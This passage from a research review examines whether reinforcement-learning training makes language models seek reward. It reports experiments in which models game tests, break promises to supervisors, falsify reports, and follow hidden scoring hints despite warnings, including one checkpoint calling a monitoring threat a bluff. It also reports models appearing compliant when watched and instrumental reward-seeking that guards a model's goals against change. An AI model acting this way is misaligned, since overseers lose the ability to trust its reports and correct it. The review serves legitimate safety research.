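These studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and some mid-range commercial ones, and they say that very large models remain untested. The studies also differed in what they measured. When Song and colleagues removed the rewards, they compared the best result so far on each problem, whereas Kwon and colleagues mostly compared average results. Rewards could help a model find an occasional better answer without much effect on its typical one.

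The reversed-reward experiment is close to Hubinger's proposed test of altering the reward an agent observes. By that standard, the models didn't take their goal from the rewards, because they kept writing programs that passed the tests, as the task description required. A user therefore can't rely on low scores to correct a model that has misunderstood the task.

A description of what earns approval can influence a model more than a score does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents working alone cheated on a faulty test, against their instructions. With an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

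### How long a goal from context lasts

If a goal comes only from the prompt, removing the relevant text should remove the goal, because the weights haven't changed. The available evidence fits this, although few experiments test it directly. *M-CARE* (2026) had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They mostly betrayed each other when instructed to compete, but cooperated about 95% of the time without that instruction. When Song and colleagues kept only the last three attempts in the prompt, their models lost some of the improvement.

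A model can also stop pursuing a goal that is still stated in its context. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, the instruction stayed in the prompt throughout, but many models stopped following it after a few replies that went against it. An early mistake could therefore persist, because the model's own mistaken replies become examples that later replies may follow.

Agents that keep notes can carry a goal from one session to the next. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make false proofs pass an automatic check and saved the method in its memory for future runs. Other agents found the resulting proofs in a shared library. The notes and proofs were stored outside the session, so developers would have had to find and delete them, as well as start a new session, to remove their influence.

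The model's way of choosing a goal from its prompt is stored in its weights, so deleting every copy of the text does not remove it. Gopher would presumably have asked "What's 6?" again if given ten examples with two unknowns another time.

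## Whether reward becomes the goal shared by every task

A model trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks, each scored differently, might end up with the single goal of getting a high score, since that goal fits every task. Suppose an agent trains in three games that reward collecting coins, cheese and keys respectively. The goal "get a high score" explains its success in all three games, while "get coins" explains it only in the first. If training favours goals that work across many tasks, each additional game should strengthen the goal of getting a high score.

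Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give a version of this argument for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, citing *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and other earlier work. A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a program that tests its code. Keeping track of what the grader rewards is a good strategy under almost any reward function, so a model could learn it in one environment and use it in the next.

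They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. The CoinRun agent, which saw only the screen, couldn't have been a reward-seeker either. So the argument mainly concerns models that know something about how developers train them.

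### One goal or one for each environment

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motivations would lead a model to act in ways that training reinforces. One is reward-seeking, and another is what they call a kludge, a collection of separate motivations that together earn full reward. In the three games, a kludge could be "get coins in the first game, cheese in the second and keys in the third", which fits the training as well as "get a high score" does.

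The goals lead to different behavior in new games. The table also includes the goal the designers presumably intended, following the instruction for each game. It describes an agent that is told to fetch a gem and knows what raises the score.

| Goal | Gems score, and an old coin is lying nearby | A fault gives points for touching a wall instead |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, cheese and keys | Possibly the coin | Nothing in particular |
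| Whatever the instruction names | The gem | The gem |
| A high score | The gem | The wall |

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training will produce a very piecemeal kludge, because such a kludge does badly in each new training environment until it gains another piece. If the model already knows which actions would score well there, training will strengthen whatever makes it act on that knowledge. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns, which many texts reinforce, while only one text reinforces a memorized sentence.

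But they also think it highly plausible that training uses too few kinds of incentive to rule out a kludge. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model could do almost perfectly with a separate motivation for each. So the number of environments is probably the wrong thing to count. If ten thousand programming tasks all grade the answer by running tests, training on them doesn't favor the goal "get a high score" over "make the tests pass". Brown and Young's maze agents also ended up with something like a kludge, keeping preferences from their first goal while learning a second, though they had no information about a grader.

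More varied training can't expose reward-seeking the way moving the coin exposes an agent that always runs right. No level penalizes a competent reward-seeker, because it pursues the reward itself. It scores as high as an agent with the intended goal when the grader is accurate, and higher when the grader makes mistakes.

Training may still not find the goal. Mallen and Shlegeris note that current models often miss rewards they could have exploited, because they never tried the relevant behaviour, and that pretraining still strongly influences what they do. The intended goal may also have an advantage if developers make it very prominent in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking should be taken seriously because it is a simple goal and a model can act on it without unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. But the same reasons also support several closely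 related goals.

### How many environments it might take

*Physics of RL* turns the shared-goal argument into equations. In a given environment, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Let $s$ be its average reward when it does so, and $l$ its average reward when it relies on "local skill", meaning habits suited to that environment. Its expected reward is then

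$$R=p\,s+(1-p)\,l.$$

Training can increase $R$ by making reward-seeking more common or by improving either skill. The equations describe $p$, $s$ and $l$ with S-shaped curves, so the pressure towards more reward-seeking is proportional to $p(1-p)(s-l)$, and the pressure towards better local skill is proportional to $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$. A behaviour that the model rarely shows therefore gets little reinforcement, even if it works well.

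Suppose a model reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000, and earns 0.7 when it does and 0.4 when it doesn't. If it learns reward-seeking and local skill equally easily, the pressure towards reward-seeking is about 0.0003 and the pressure towards local skill is about 0.24, about 800 times as strong. In a single environment, local skill would catch up long before reward-seeking became common.

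Suppose that reward-seeking carries over fully between environments and local skill doesn't carry over at all. With 800 environments, the small pressures towards reward-seeking add up to match the pressure towards local skill in any one environment. If the model had reasoned about reward in one attempt out of 100 at the start, 80 environments would have been enough. Splitting a fixed amount of training among the environments wouldn't change the comparison, because it would weaken both pressures equally.

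Simulations in *Physics of RL*, with up to 10,000 environments, show the same pattern. Reward-seeking comes to dominate above some critical number of environments, which is higher if reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The author assumes that reward-seeking helps on average from the beginning and carries over to other environments at least as well as direct skills do. The result depends heavily on that second assumption. One reader pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably carries over well too. If ordinary skills benefit as much from variety, adding environments needn't favour reward-seeking. The author thinks researchers should test the equations on small language models before anyone takes their details seriously.

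### Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research looked for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, including research papers, company memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of programming and another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles of their code.

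Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be how often a style feature $f$ appears in the code of the copy that believes the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

If a model uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs when it believes the grader prefers them, and in 40% when it believes the users do, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so the researchers often replaced each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 98% is about five times as large as a rise from 50% to 58%.

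The experiments include a second party because a model that learns of a grader's preference may infer that other people share it. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership endorsed the law, and adopted the style. Giving the two parties opposing preferences removes most of this ambiguity. The researchers also chose style features with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents never described a model acting on the preferences, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

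They first checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over the users. The original model, gpt-oss-120b, had also favoured the grader, but the training shifted it towards the users on every set of tasks.

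Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied two models for a more independent check. It had trained both on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both had learned to do so. For one style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less thoroughly.

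The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't make a model adopt the kind of loop the grader favoured. So these models had apparently learned something broader. But the researchers compared them with models without the extra training, so the same amount of training with tests that couldn't be edited might also have widened the gap.

### The trend during o3's training

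The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of four parties, and two directions of preference. They included the fourth party, an invented EU regulation, as a control because they expected it to matter least.

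Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the EU regulation. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend towards the grader was clear on short programming tasks and weaker on some others. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and the users probably shrank.

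The researchers then tested honesty instead of programming style. To get access to a tool it needed, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other version, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded completing tasks at all costs. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

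| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying official reports, produced a similar pattern. The late checkpoint kept its promises more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less often when it believed the opposite. An evaluation that looked like a test of honesty could therefore have made the late checkpoint seem more trustworthy than the early one.

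Later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning, so the trend in programming style might just reflect better recall. But the trend remained when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a claim correctly. That check kept few answers, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's in each of ten sets of tasks. The trend also held among answers with reasoning of similar length.

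It's still possible that the concept "grader" is closer to programming than "user" or "leadership", and that more training on code made it more prominent. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that test.

The rise fits the shared-goal argument, but it comes from a single training run. The checkpoints differ in how long they had trained, and the researchers didn't control how many environments each had seen. Nearly all the tests also involved programming, so a kludge that included "please the grader when writing code" could produce the same results.

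### A hint about scoring

*Physics of RL* describes how reward-seeking might spread, and *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* shows what it looks like in a single answer, using a much simpler experiment. Researchers directly instructed checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run to produce a certain kind of number. A hint elsewhere in the prompt indicated that odd numbers, which the instruction didn't ask for, would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3 did, across several wordings of the instruction.

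Over training, the model increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade", but it didn't follow hints about a cost or a loss, so it wasn't just obeying whichever line stood out. The late checkpoint even worked out and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being hard to read.

Warnings helped less than one might expect. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when the prompt explained that this would be misaligned, and when the prompt included a threat that people would read its reasoning. In some of the cases with the threat, the checkpoint's reasoning described the threat as a bluff.

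This test resembles the altered-reward test proposed for meta-learned agents, but it uses a description of the reward instead of the reward itself. Putting the description in the prompt makes the result harder to interpret, because a model may treat it as another instruction or recognize the set-up as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example of the second problem, in which a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked like evidence against reward-seeking, although its reasoning was about reward.

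### Learning about 52 flaws and practising 47

A stronger test of the kludge would be to describe a whole class of rewarded behaviours to a model, train it on some of them, and see whether it also adopted the rest. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They invented 52 flaws in reward models, which are networks that score answers in place of human judges. One invented flaw was overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and another was preferring a way of naming variables that is unusual in Python.

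The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents describing all 52 flaws. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. The examples left out every situation where one of the other five could apply. Those five included preferences for poems followed by extra rhymes about the poem and for legal answers that end by urging the reader to report crimes to the emergency services.

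The table shows how often the model exploited a flaw when it had an opportunity. The rates start above zero because some ordinary answers, such as a recipe for chocolate cake, happen to fit a flaw.

| Stage | 47 trained flaws | 5 held-out flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating examples | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

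Forty-seven separate habits would not explain the last column, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes gives a model no reason to add rhymes to a poem. Given what the documents said, the goal "do what reward models rate highly" would lead a model to do both. When the researchers left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, the model was much less likely to show behaviours that training had not rewarded. So knowing about the class as a whole seems to have led the model to apply the goal beyond the behaviours that training had rewarded.

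The model also exploited new flaws described in its prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with superfluous blocks of code, and asked about one of the other articles. The trained model sometimes added such a block to its answer, and did so more often when the preference was attributed to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. Before the model was trained on other flaws, there was almost no difference.

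This is good evidence that a model can generalize in this way, but weaker evidence that ordinary training would lead to it. The researchers made the examples by instructing a model to maximize its reward-model score, then deleting the instruction and the model's reasoning, so the examples came from a model playing the role of a reward-seeker. Reinforcement learning could produce the goal without these examples, although they helped the model try the relevant behaviours.

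Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other choices of held-out flaws and got similar results. But they always trained on 47 flaws, so it's unclear how many are needed to get this result. With only two or three, separate habits might have explained what the model learned.

### When exploits spread between environments

If training produces a general goal of getting reward, a model that learns to exploit one grader should start to exploit others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). They trained a model to use one of three kinds of exploit and measured all three: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing needlessly long answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks.

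Training on programming raised the rate of giving in to users from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded it. Training on giving in to users raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. The starting rates come from the model before reinforcement learning, so some of the increase could result from further training in general rather than from learning to exploit a grader.

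Training on all three kinds produced higher rates than training on any one of them. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to varying the number of environments. But the model trained on all three had directly practiced every exploit in the test, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether it had the same total amount of training. So the result doesn't show that variety itself strengthened a shared goal.

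In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in one programming environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on problems from the practice site LeetCode. They cheated less on the LeetCode problems, perhaps because these were so hard that cheating succeeded less often.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training a model's character could prevent the problem. The researchers first trained some models to follow assigned rules or a set of values. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning in programming environments where cheating was possible, and evaluated them on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or writing special cases. The character training didn't prevent cheating.

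Reward-seeking doesn't always spread to every task. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an Anthropic model that exploited rewards in programming tasks but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. That looks more like a kludge, with a different motivation for each setting. But Beigi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a model that had learned exploits in one domain later appeared compliant when monitored and pursued other objectives when unobserved.

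Cheating in a new environment doesn't show why the model cheated. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists motives such as seeking reward, seeking to appear successful, a mixture of narrower motivations, and a long-term plan that reward happens to serve. The model might also have learned that careless shortcuts are normal. The experiments with invented documents are more informative about goals, because they changed a model's belief about what a grader rewards and then measured whether its behaviour changed to match.

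### Safety training and the motive for seeking reward

Developers don't release models straight from a capabilities-focused run. The released o3 followed the scoring hint less often than the late checkpoint, apparently because of its safety training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader suggested that safety training might have removed the tendency or only masked it. One of the researchers replied that the training had certainly not removed it completely, because the released o3 still exploited rewards in actual use. Its good behaviour also depended partly on recognizing alignment tests.

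According to Højmark and colleagues, safety training could have this limited effect because a reward-seeker penalized for lying may learn that graders punish lying in similar situations, and still pursue what graders reward everywhere else. They cite preliminary support from earlier experiments, in which training against scheming generalized considerably worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

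Other companies' models also show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found such signs in the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A model can represent its grader without prioritising what the grader rewards, so these findings are weaker evidence than the gaps measured in o3.

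It is also hard to tell why a model seeks reward. A terminal reward-seeker pursues reward as an end in itself, while an instrumental one pursues it to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both do what they think the grader wants, so we can't tell them apart using the gap that Højmark and colleagues measure. The difference would matter if oversight ended or could no longer affect the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing its graders.

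Mallen and Shlegeris describe a possible test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for harmful behaviour. A terminal reward-seeker would accept the offer, even if it knew that developers would then try to train the tendency away. A model that wanted to keep its influence after release would decline to avoid exposing itself.

The scoring hint resembles such an offer, and a commenter argued that a model with a long-term plan would have been unwise to follow the hint. The researcher thought the model's reasoning was too convoluted to settle the matter. A model could also have judged, perhaps correctly, that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily for cheating in a toy environment, so following the hint would have carried little risk.

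### Separating variety from length of training

If the shared-goal argument is right, training on a wider variety of tasks should make reward-seeking more likely. Comparing the o3 checkpoints can't test this, because the later ones trained for longer and may also have trained in more environments, and either could explain the growing gap. No published experiment seems to have varied only the number of environments.

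One could train copies of the same model on one, ten and a hundred environments, with the same total number of attempts, and then measure the grader gap in each copy. The experiment would have to vary the number of scoring methods separately. If a hundred environments with one scoring method widened the gap no more than a single environment did, while ten environments with ten scoring methods widened it a lot, the variety of scoring methods would matter more than the variety of tasks. The graders would have to be accurate in every environment, because otherwise the copies trained on more environments might also have more opportunities to learn exploits. Some of the final tests should have nothing to do with programming, to check whether the model had learned to seek reward in general or only where it had practised.
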